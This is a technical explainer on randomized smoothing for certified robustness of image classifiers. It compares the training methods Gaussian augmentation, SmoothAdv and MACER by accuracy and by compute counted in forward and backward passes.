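# Training cost of noise-trained classifiers for randomized smoothing

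## What is trained in randomized smoothing, and how is the cost counted?

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose predictions carry a mathematical guarantee against adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. Most defences against such attacks are empirical. They work against the attacks their designers tried, but stronger attacks have later broken many of them. Randomized smoothing is a certified defence, which means that for a given input it yields a distance within which no change can alter the prediction. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a provable defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved a tight version of the guarantee and applied it to ImageNet,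 a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which no other certified defence was feasible at the time.

Randomized smoothing uses two classifiers, but only the base classifier, an ordinary neural network, is trained. The smoothed classifier has no parameters of its own. It runs many noisy copies of an input through the base classifier and returns the most common class. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how reliably the base classifier recognizes images under heavy noise, which most networks do badly unless trained for it. Methods for this training range in cost from about the same as ordinary training to some sixty times as much, and it is not obvious that the higher-cost methods are worth the difference.

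### The certified radius

Take an image x whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Add to every value an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. If f is the base classifier and ε the noise, the smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let pA be the probability of the most frequent class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the prediction of g stays the same under every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm (its ordinary Euclidean length) is below

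R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This distance is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier returns "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for the other 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker limited to that radius could shift a single pixel value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or a hundred values by about 16 steps each (own arithmetic), and the smoothed classifier would still return "cat". The radius is sensitive to the base classifier's reliability. At the same noise level, a 60–40 split gives a radius of only 0.13, and a 99–1 split gives 1.16. Training can improve the guarantee almost entirely by raising pA on as many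 images as possible.

The formula rests on a worst-case argument. Suppose we know only that the base classifier returns class A for 90% of the noisy copies of x. Of all the classifiers that fit this fact, the worst in the two-class case, when an attacker shifts x by a perturbation δ, is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its probability of returning class A at the shifted input is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.5 and a shift of length 0.4, this is Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 0.68, so class A still wins the vote. At a length of 0.64, the probability reaches one half and the guarantee ends. The bound is tight in the sense that, for any longer shift, some base classifier with the same class probabilities has a smoothed prediction that changes.

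This argument does not depend on the network's architecture or training. The newest restatement, in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), describes this as a black-box property, meaning that the certificate depends only on the class probability. The method therefore works for networks of any size, which is its main attraction, but for the same reason the theorem does not show how to obtain a high pA.

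Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first draws 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. It then draws 100,000 more, counts how many the base classifier assigns to that class, and computes a lower confidence bound on pA. It sets pB to one minus that bound, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA), and it abstains if the bound is not above one half. In their experiments, each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the guessed class, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.99993, which allows a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5 (own arithmetic).

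### Certified accuracy, average certified radius and the test beds

A large radius has little value if the prediction is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Position* with a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. They add that a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has already tampered with the input, because adversarial examples can also be certified.

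Researchers therefore score smoothed classifiers on labelled test data, where they can check the predictions. The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, this is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unattacked images. Another common measure is the average certified radius (ACR), which averages the certified radius over the test set and counts every misclassified input as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Critics of ACR point out that a minority of very easy images can raise the average, because the radius grows steeply as pA approaches 1.

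Two test setups from the 2019 work became standard. One is ResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. The other is ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. At a certified accuracy near 50%, a sample of 500 images gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points (own arithmetic), so a gap of a point or two between training methods on ImageNet may be due to chance.

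### Why a network trained on clean images earns small radii

The noise in randomized smoothing is far larger than the perturbations the method protects against. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to each of them typically moves the image a distance of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 in the example above (own arithmetic). With so many dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies land near the original image. Cohen and colleagues describe clean and noisy images as virtually disjoint sets once σ is moderately high. Standard training uses only clean images, so there is no reason to expect the network to classify noisy ones correctly.

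Networks trained without noise get much weaker certificates. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compared smoothed networks trained with and without noise. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, certified accuracy was 59% with noise training and 7% without it. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the figures were 52% and 4%. Even with no attack, the smoothed CIFAR-10 network trained without noise was only 10% accurate, the same as random guessing among ten classes. When the votes scatter over many classes, pA is small, so under the radius formula the certified radius is small or the procedure abstains.

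In later work, plain smoothing still depends on noise training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still assumes that the base classifier needs noisy or adversarial training examples unless a denoiser cleans the input first. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) reproduce the sharp drop for networks trained on clean images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They list the need for noise training as one of the technique's two main practical drawbacks because it adds training cost, can lower accuracy on clean images and rules out certifying an unmodified off-the-shelf model.

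### Gaussian augmentation, the baseline method

The simplest remedy is to train on the kind of input that the base classifier will later receive. Following Lecuyer and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues trained with Gaussian data augmentation. Whenever an image comes up in training, the program adds one fresh draw of Gaussian noise to it, normally at the same σ as in certification, and the network then learns from the noisy image and the correct label in the usual way. If F(x) denotes the probability that the network's softmax output assigns to the correct class, the loss for one image is

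E[−log F(x + ε)],

which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss averaged over the noise.

This choice also has a mathematical justification. Ideally, training would maximize log P(f(x + ε) = c), where P is the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class c under noise. That probability is an average of ones and zeros, so it has no useful gradient. Replacing the ones and zeros with softmax probabilities gives a differentiable approximation, log E[F(x + ε)]. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least as large as E[log F(x + ε)], which is the negative of the augmentation loss. Minimizing the loss therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation to the original objective.

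Gaussian augmentation takes little compute because it optimizes the bound, which is an average of logarithms, rather than the logarithm of an average. One noise draw gives an unbiased estimate of an average of logarithms, so a single noisy copy per image is enough to train correctly. For the logarithm of an average, an estimate from one draw is biased, and a good estimate takes several noisy copies of the same image. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training could be improved, perhaps by training the base classifier to maximize certified accuracy at some chosen radius.

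In each epoch (one run through the training set), the only work that Gaussian augmentation adds to standard training is drawing random numbers and adding them to the inputs. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) leaves this step out of its compute totals; in its implementation, adding Gaussian noise took at least some 25,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than running the smallest network in the study. An epoch with Gaussian augmentation therefore takes practically the same amount of computation as one without it. ImageNet training with Gaussian augmentation took Cohen and colleagues about three days on four graphics cards.

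The noise lowers accuracy. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, with the same σ in training and certification.

| Noise level σ | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1 | at 1.25 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
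| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at small ones. The abrupt zeros in the upper rows occur because the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. The area under the row for σ = 0.5, up to a radius of 1.5, corresponds to an ACR of about 0.51 (own arithmetic). Any training method that uses more compute has to beat these numbers. They are somewhat uncertain, because Salman and colleagues report different results for the same baseline: 59% instead of 61% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, and 52% instead of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

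### When training on noise helps and when it does not

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that noise training does harm for some data, although practitioners treat it as a necessity. Their analysis separates two noise levels that are usually chosen together, α for training and β for smoothing. It covers two-class problems and assumes that training finds the best possible classifier for the data it receives. They study the excess risk, which is the error rate of the smoothed classifier on unattacked inputs minus the error rate of the original classifier.

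The outcome depends on what Pal and Sulam call the interference distance, which is roughly the average distance between the separate regions of input space that belong to the same class. Where these regions are far apart, smoothing wears away the edges of each one, and training on noise wears them away further. Pal and Sulam proved that, for a family of such data sets, the smoothed classifier makes the fewest errors with no training noise. They also derived an upper bound on the excess risk for any data in a bounded space, and the bound rises with both α and β. Without some assumption about the data, there is therefore no theoretical reason to expect noise training to help.

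The result can reverse when the islands are close together. Pal and Sulam show this with a one-dimensional example in which a narrow gap of class 0 separates two stretches of class 1.

1. Smooth the original classifier with noise just wide enough to tip the whole area to class 0. The smoothed classifier is now wrong on both stretches of class 1.
2. Train on noise first instead. The noise blurs the gap away, and the base classifier assigns the whole area to class 1.
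3. Smooth this new base classifier with the same noise as before. The area stays in class 1, and the only errors left are those inside the narrow gap.

If the gap is wider than half the width of the training noise, too little of class 1 is nearby to fill it, and the benefit disappears.

Real images appear to behave like the close islands. Pal and Sulam trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 at finely spaced noise levels between 0 and 1 and smoothed each network at a range of levels. Some training noise always lowered the error. The evidence is indirect because they know of no efficient way to measure the interference distance of a real data set, so they infer the regime from these results. It is still good support for the common practice on image benchmarks, but the practice may not carry over to every kind of data.

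Pal and Sulam's experiments also showed that the best training noise need not equal the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues, however, held the smoothing noise at 0.5, varied the training noise and found that any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, with too little training noise lowering it more than too much. Pal and Sulam measured errors on unattacked images over a fine grid of noise levels, whereas Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy at a few alternative levels. The error rate on attacked images can't be lower than the error rate on unattacked ones, but the training noise that minimizes errors on unattacked images does not have to be the best for certified accuracy. Matching the two noise levels is a sensible default, but there is no proof that it is optimal.

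An earlier theoretical paper, *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020), describes how training with noise reduces the set of classifiers that can fit the training data. The network loses some expressiveness but becomes more robust, and its test accuracy moves closer to its training accuracy.

### Counting the cost of training

Reported training hours depend on the graphics card, the software and the year, so the number of times the network has to run is a better basis for comparing methods. The rule for counting these runs follows from how neural networks learn.

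A forward pass computes the network's prediction for an input. Most of the computation in each layer is one multiplication of the layer's weights by its incoming values (the activations). The backward pass computes gradients, using two multiplications of the same size per layer. One gives the gradient for the layer's weights, and the other gives the gradient for its incoming activations, which is used to compute the gradients in the layer below. If a forward pass counts as 1 unit of compute, each of the two sets of gradients also takes about 1 unit.

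| Operation on one input | What it computes | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | prediction only | 1 |
| Attack step | prediction and gradient for the input | 2 |
| Training pass | prediction, gradients for activations and for weights | 3 |

An attack step is part of adversarial training, in which the program searches for a harmful perturbation of each image and then trains on the perturbed image. The search changes only the image, so it can skip computing gradients for the weights.

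The research group Epoch AI tested the rule and found that the backward pass can take between one and three times as much computation as the forward pass, depending on the network and the batch size. For deep convolutional networks with large batches, like those considered here, the ratio is almost always close to two. The first layer has a lower ratio because ordinary training needs no gradient for the image itself, but this makes little difference in a network with 50 or 110 layers. Epoch AI's researchers had to correct for some operations that their profiling software miscounted, so an independent check is useful.

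*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a count for adversarial training without smoothing. Each training iteration runs 10 attack steps at 2 units each, and one more forward pass on the clean image brings the search to 21 units. The loss function compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, which requires two forward passes (2 units) and a backward pass through both (4 units). The total is 27 units, and PyTorch's operation counter gave the same figure. An ordinary training iteration takes 3 units, so this form of adversarial training uses nine times as much compute per iteration.

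For a whole training run the rule is

total cost = epochs × examples × passes per example,

where a pass means a training pass of 3 units and an attack step counts as two thirds of one. With Gaussian augmentation, 100 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 cost 5 million training passes. A method that trained on two noisy copies of every image would need 10 million. If it also took 150 epochs to converge, it would need 15 million, and its overhead factor relative to Gaussian augmentation would be 3. A comparison of cost per epoch would miss a third of that bill. The choice of baseline hardly matters as long as it is standard training or Gaussian augmentation, because the two cost nearly the same.

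These totals exclude certification, which takes about 100,000 noisy queries per input. In 2019, that took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on Cohen and colleagues' hardware.

Pass counts predict training hours only roughly. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that most network architectures used between 30% and 75% of a graphics card's theoretical speed, so two runs with equal counts could differ in duration by a factor of 2.5 (own arithmetic). *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) applies the same 1–2–3 rule to language models. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, its more efficient training method cut the estimated computation by 31.5% and the measured time by 31.8%. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the measured time fell by only 12.7%, less than estimated, probably because memory operations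 and other fixed overheads do not shrink with the arithmetic.

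## Why does adversarial training of a smoothed classifier cost so much?

Gaussian augmentation takes one training pass per image because it trains the network on a single noisy copy, without searching for a harder one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, kept the networks and certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues and changed only the training. For each image, their method, SmoothAdv, searches for a small perturbation that makes the smoothed classifier less confident in the correct class, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. The search accounts for most of the computation because every step runs the network forward and backward on all the noisy copies.

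The search is a heuristic and may miss the most harmful perturbation. The guarantee still holds because it comes from certifying the finished classifier in the usual way. The only risk of a weak attack during training is a lower pA. Developers can therefore use fewer attack steps and noise samples to save compute, at the risk of lower certified accuracy.

### What the attack maximizes

Because a count of votes has no useful gradient, Salman and colleagues attack a softer version of the smoothed classifier that averages the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies. With F again standing for the probability of the correct class, ε for the noise and δ for the perturbation, the attack looks for the δ that maximizes

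−log E[F(x + δ + ε)], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

The limit ρ is the attack radius, which the experimenter chooses. Cohen and colleagues earlier suggested a similar objective, E[−log F(x + δ + ε)], which averages the losses instead of the probabilities. They found attacks based on it ineffective.

An example with two noisy copies shows why the order matters (own arithmetic). Before any perturbation, the base classifier gets one copy wrong and the other right. Perturbation A affects only the misclassified copy, and perturbation B affects only the correctly classified one.

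| | Probability of the correct class on the two copies | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.90 and 0.01 | 2.36 | 0.79 |
| Perturbation A | 0.90 and 0.0001 | 4.66 | 0.80 |
| Perturbation B | 0.30 and 0.01 | 2.90 | 1.86 |

A is the stronger attack on the average of the losses but changes no votes, while B is the stronger attack on the loss of the average and probably takes a vote from the correct class. Averaging the losses gives every copy's gradient equal weight. The SmoothAdv objective weights each copy's gradient by its share of the total probability, so the first copy gets 99% of the weight in the unperturbed case above.

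The better objective is also the one that needs more compute, because a good estimate of the logarithm of an average takes several noisy copies. Salman and colleagues estimate the expectation with m noise samples and differentiate

−log((1/m) Σ F(x + δ + εᵢ)).

The estimate is biased, but it approaches the true gradient as the number of samples, m, grows. Training used 1, 2, 4 or 8 samples. With a single sample, the two objectives are identical.

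### One training step

For each image in a batch, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise and set the perturbation to zero.
2. Add the current perturbation to all m noisy copies, run them through the base classifier and average the softmax probabilities.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation and move the perturbation one step in the direction that raises the loss.
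4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken T steps.
5. Add the final perturbation to the same m noisy copies and update the network's weights on all of them.

The noise samples stay the same throughout, including in the final update. Salman and colleagues reuse them to stabilize the attack, because fresh noise would change the loss surface at each of the T steps. The reuse saves hardly any compute, because all m copies become new inputs whenever the perturbation changes, and the network has to process them again.

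The final update returns to the simpler loss, which is the average of the m individual cross-entropy losses, according to the supplement to *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. SmoothAdv therefore ends with a form of Gaussian augmentation that uses m noisy copies instead of one and centres them on the perturbed image.

The attack radius is zero in the first epoch and rises linearly to its full value over the first ten. This warm-up limits the size of the perturbation early in training but does not change the number of steps in the procedure.

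### Counting the passes

Each of the T attack steps processes m noisy copies of the image, so attacking one image takes T × m forward and backward passes. The weight update that follows adds m training passes. If every backward pass also computed gradients for the weights, the total would be m(T + 1) training passes.

The attack does not need those weight gradients. Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, contains a modified version of Salman and colleagues' attack code. It requests the gradient for the perturbation alone, although it differs from the paper in drawing fresh noise at each step and in limiting the largest change to any pixel value instead of the ℓ2 norm. At 2 units for an attack step and 3 for a training pass, the cost for one image is

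2Tm + 3m = m(2T + 3) units, or m(2T + 3)/3 training passes.

The table shows both counts for settings from the paper (own arithmetic). The last two columns also give the overhead factors per epoch relative to Gaussian augmentation.

| Setting | Noise samples m | Attack steps T | Training passes, weight gradients skipped | Training passes, weight gradients computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD attack | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
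| ImageNet, DDN attack | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, selected models at σ = 0.5 and 1 | 2 | 10 | 15.3 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, selected model at σ = 0.25 | 4 | 10 | 30.7 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, most expensive setting tried | 8 | 10 | 61.3 | 88 |

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* chose its SmoothAdv baselines, the "selected models", from the best-performing models that Salman and colleagues released. None of the selected models used eight noise samples. The overhead of about 60 comes from the edge of the search grid, and about 15 to 31 is more representative of the published CIFAR-10 results.

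The two factors multiply, so the compute rises quickly. With ten steps and one noise sample, SmoothAdv takes 7.7 training passes, roughly the same as the ninefold overhead the previous section counted for ordinary adversarial training. Each further noise sample adds another 7.7. At ten steps the attack accounts for 87% of the compute, so updating the weights on one noisy copy instead of m would save little.

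Salman and colleagues trained for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. On that schedule, Gaussian augmentation would take 7.5 million training passes. At T = 10, SmoothAdv would take 115 million passes with m = 2 and 460 million with m = 8. Their runs lasted from a few hours to a few days on one graphics card, depending on m and T.

A graphics card can process the m noisy copies of each image in parallel if they fit in its memory. With Salman and colleagues' batch size of 256 images, eight copies of each make 2,048 inputs at a time. Torchattacks by default splits anything larger than this into smaller chunks. But the T attack steps must run one after another, because each starts from the perturbation that the previous one produced.

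### Two ways to simplify the attack

Salman and colleagues considered an estimator that needs no backward pass during the attack. A result known as Stein's lemma gives the gradient of the smoothed probability as

E[(ε/σ²) F(x + δ + ε)].

To estimate the gradient, the program only has to run the noisy copies forward, multiply each noise vector by the probability its copy received, and average the results. The estimate is unbiased, saves time and memory, and works even for a classifier that returns only a class label. It would reduce the computation to m(T + 3)/3 training passes, or about 35 instead of 61 for m = 8 and T = 10 (own arithmetic).

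In practice, the attack was weak. Salman and colleagues suspected that the estimate varies too much from one noise draw to the next, and a rough calculation supports them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a noise vector divided by σ² has a length of about 111, so a copy with a probability of 0.5 contributes a vector of length 55. The smoothness result behind the certified radius limits the gradient being estimated to a length of about 0.8. Averaging m copies shrinks the random part only by a factor of √m, so it would take some 5,000 copies to bring it down to the size of the largest possible gradient (own arithmetic). Running that many copies would take far more computation than the backward passes they replace. The backward pass avoids this problem because it computes how the network's output depends on all 3,072 input values at once.

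The other simplification is to attack the base classifier, as in ordinary adversarial training, and apply smoothing later. Salman and colleagues tried two forms of this, one that trained on the adversarial examples as they were and one that added Gaussian noise to them first. Both used two attack steps, as did the SmoothAdv models in the comparison, which used a single noise sample. All three methods therefore required the same 2.3 training passes per image, so the comparison isolates the effect of attacking the smoothed classifier rather than the base one. SmoothAdv gave higher certified accuracy overall.

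The likely reason is that clean and noisy images are far apart. An attack on the base classifier searches for weak points near the clean image, but the smoothed classifier queries the network only on noisy images far from it, where the same perturbation may have a quite different effect. SmoothAdv with one noise sample adds the noise before the search, so it finds a perturbation that is harmful to a noisy copy and trains on that same copy.

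One noise sample is enough for useful training, even though it produces a weak attack on a trained model. When Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' trained classifiers, SmoothAdv with one sample did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, but it improved with more samples, up to about 128. A perturbation fitted to one noise draw probably transfers poorly to the thousands of other draws that decide the vote. This matters less in training, because training pairs the perturbation with the same noise it was fitted to, and later epochs use new draws.

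### How the choice of attack affects the number of steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of two search methods Salman and colleagues used, searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most within the attack radius ρ. It takes T steps of size 2ρ/T and shortens the perturbation to ρ whenever it grows longer than that. If each step covers the full 2ρ/T, as is usual in ℓ2 attacks, even a single step reaches the edge of the allowed region, which makes T = 1 workable on ImageNet.

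The other method, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), looks for the shortest perturbation that causes an error, adjusting its length separately from its direction. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, 2019) reported that DDN needs about 100 times fewer iterations than the Carlini–Wagner attack, an established method with the same aim. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took under 10 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. That made the approach practical for training, where the attack runs on every image in every epoch. Salman and colleagues cut the number of steps further, to between 2 and 10, and still got good results. A DDN step takes as much computation as a PGD step, since both need one gradient for each noisy copy.

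The table shows how certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed with the number of steps at σ = 0.5, with an attack radius of 1 and one noise sample. The cost column is this report's own calculation.

| Training | Attack steps T | Training passes per image | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | at 0.5 | at 1 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0 | 1 | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| SmoothAdv, PGD | 2 | 2.3 | 57% | 46% | 33% | 23% |
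| SmoothAdv, PGD | 4 | 3.7 | 56% | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| SmoothAdv, PGD | 6 | 5.0 | 55% | 45% | 35% | 24% |
| SmoothAdv, PGD | 10 | 7.7 | 55% | 45% | 33% | 24% |
| SmoothAdv, DDN | 2 | 2.3 | 63% | 44% | 25% | 14% |
| SmoothAdv, DDN | 4 | 3.7 | 63% | 46% | 30% | 16% |
| SmoothAdv, DDN | 6 | 5.0 | 62% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv, DDN | 10 | 7.7 | 62% | 47% | 32% | 19% |

With PGD, the steps after the second gave no measurable improvement and more than tripled the computation needed for training. With DDN, certified accuracy at the larger radii kept rising as steps were added, but ten DDN steps did no better at those radii than two PGD steps. DDN preserved more accuracy on unattacked images.

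The PGD and DDN labels in this table may be swapped, because the paper's detailed tables contradict each other about which results belong to which attack. This table follows the captions of the tables on noise samples, which fit how the attacks work. PGD pushes every image to the edge of the allowed region, so a larger attack radius should lower accuracy on unattacked images much more with PGD than with DDN, and with these labels it does.

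### What more noise samples bought

Salman and colleagues compared the best models for each number of noise samples and concluded that more samples tend to give higher certified accuracy, but this trend does not hold for every setting. With ten DDN steps, σ = 0.5 and an attack radius of 2, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 29% with one sample to 33% with two and 34% with four, then fell to 29% with eight.

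At σ = 0.25 and an attack radius of 1, going from four samples to eight lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57% to 40%, below the 43% of Gaussian augmentation. The eight-sample model was also much less accurate on unattacked images, so the training run itself may have gone badly. Each result comes from a single run, so it is unclear whether eight samples are harmful or this run was unlucky, but the results give little reason to use the extra compute that eight samples need.

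The full set of experiments shows how much of the improvement is possible with little training compute. The next table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each radius, taken over all noise levels and, for SmoothAdv, also over both attacks and all attack radii.

| Training | Training passes per image | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
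| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 60% | 43% | 32% | 23% | 17% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| SmoothAdv, m = 1 and T = 2 | 2.3 | 69% | 53% | 45% | 35% | 31% | 26% | 23% | 18% | 15% |
| SmoothAdv, best of all settings | 2.3 to 61 | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 33% | 29% | 24% | 18% | 16% |

The CIFAR-10 setting that used the least training compute achieved 12 of the 15 percentage points that SmoothAdv gained over Gaussian augmentation at radius 1, and the whole gain at radius 2. The bottom row's remaining advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because its results are the best of many more models. The added samples and steps seem most useful at small radii, where they give gains of up to 5 points.

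The attack radius had a larger effect than either of the two settings that add computation, and raising it adds no passes. With PGD, one noise sample, two steps and σ = 0.5, increasing the attack radius from 0.25 to 2 raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 15% to 26%, but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 64% to 47%. The right value depends on which certified radii matter, and finding it takes several training runs.

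On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used only one noise sample, with one PGD step or two DDN steps. Certified accuracy still rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at radius 2 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. The test sample had only 500 images, but sampling error would not easily explain gaps this large. By pass count, training these models took at most 2.3 times as much compute as training with Gaussian augmentation.

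The attack steps nevertheless became the main argument for replacing SmoothAdv. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) criticized it for still relying on attack iterations that take a lot of computation. The paper also listed several ways to speed up ordinary adversarial training. One reuses each adversarial example several times within an iteration, another limits backpropagation during the attack to the first layer, and a third approximates the loss around each image as linear. All three reduce the computation for the T steps, but an attack on a smoothed classifier would still have to average over m noisy copies.

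## Does maximizing the certified radius directly avoid that cost?

SmoothAdv increases certified radii indirectly, by searching for harmful perturbations and training the network to withstand them. MACER, short for "maximizing the certified radius", was developed by Zhai and colleagues and instead estimates the radius from its formula and trains the network to increase it. This removes the attack steps, but on CIFAR-10 MACER uses 16 noise samples per image and nearly three times as many epochs as other methods. A default run takes fewer passes than the SmoothAdv setting that uses the most, but about three times as many as training the SmoothAdv models selected at σ = 0.5 and 1.

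### Two kinds of certified error

At a given radius r, a smoothed classifier makes a classification error on an image if it returns the wrong class, and a robustness error if it returns the right class with a certified radius below r. No image can have both errors, so the certified error at r is the sum of the two error rates.

MACER has a separate loss for each. The loss for classification errors is the usual cross-entropy. For robustness errors, it is a hinge loss, a penalty that shrinks in a straight line as the certified radius R grows and stays at zero from a certain point on:

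λ · max(r + s − R, 0).

Here s is a small safety margin and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only to images that the smoothed classifier gets right, since a larger radius around a wrong prediction would only make the mistake more robust. A correctly classified image with a radius below r incurs a penalty of at least λs. If λ is at least 1/s, that penalty is at least 1, so the penalty is never smaller than the robustness error it replaces.

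### A radius with a usable gradient

Reducing this penalty by gradient descent requires computing how R changes with the network's weights. Certification estimates R by counting votes, and the count has no useful gradient. If 12 of 16 noisy copies receive the correct class, a tiny change in the weights almost always leaves the count at 12.

Zhai and colleagues therefore replace the votes with softmax probabilities, much as Salman and colleagues did for their attack. Write q_c for the average probability of the correct class over the m noisy copies and q_b for that of the strongest other class. The estimated radius is then

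R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q_c) − Φ⁻¹(q_b)),

which changes smoothly with the weights. With exact averages, the formula is a valid certificate for a classifier that averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Zhai and colleagues still certify their finished models by counting votes, because that gave larger radii in their tests.

MACER multiplies the network's outputs by a constant β before the softmax to bring the probabilities closer to votes. At the default β = 16, a 60–40 split between two classes for one copy becomes 99.8–0.2 (own arithmetic). At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius (ACR) stayed between 0.70 and 0.72 for every tested β from 1 to 32, then fell to 0.58 at β = 64, probably because the probabilities were so close to votes that most of the gradient was lost again. MACER uses the large β only in the radius term, which keeps training stable.

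The function Φ⁻¹ causes a further problem because it becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1. Its slope is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, about 37 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999 (own arithmetic). Without a limit, the images the network already handles best could produce enormous gradients and disrupt training. The hinge loss prevents this by dropping an image from the radius term once its estimated radius reaches r + s. Zhai and colleagues proved that the gradient of Φ⁻¹ stays bounded under this restriction.

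In practice they set the cutoff through γ = 2(r + s)/σ, with a default of 8. This stops the penalty at a radius of 4σ, just above the 3.8σ that certification with 100,000 samples can return, so the cutoff excludes no radius that certification could confirm. The slope at the cutoff can still reach about 7,500 (own arithmetic). A much lower cutoff reduces ACR. With γ = 2, which stops the penalty at a radius of σ, ACR at σ = 0.5 was 0.549 instead of 0.712.

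### The full objective and one iteration

Let ξ stand for Φ⁻¹(q_c) − Φ⁻¹(q_b). The loss for one image is

−log q_c + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0),

where the second term counts only if q_c is larger than q_b. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise for each image in the batch and make m noisy copies.
2. Run all the copies through the base classifier and average the softmax probabilities for each image.
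3. Compute the cross-entropy loss from the average probability of the correct class.
4. If the correct class has the highest average, find the runner-up and compute ξ.
5. If ξ is below γ, add the weighted shortfall to the loss.
6. Run one backward pass through all the copies and update the weights.

For example, at σ = 0.5 and the default λ of 4 for that noise level, the network might be almost certain of the correct class on 12 of an image's 16 noisy copies and almost certain of one wrong class on the other four. The two classes' average probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25, which gives ξ = 1.35 and an estimated radius of 0.34. The radius term is 6.65, while the cross-entropy term is only about 0.29. If training corrects the predictions on three of the four misclassified copies, the estimated radius rises to 0.77 and the radius term falls to 4.9 (own arithmetic). Cross-entropy alone would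 do little to improve the predictions on this image, because the smoothed classifier already gets it right by a wide margin.

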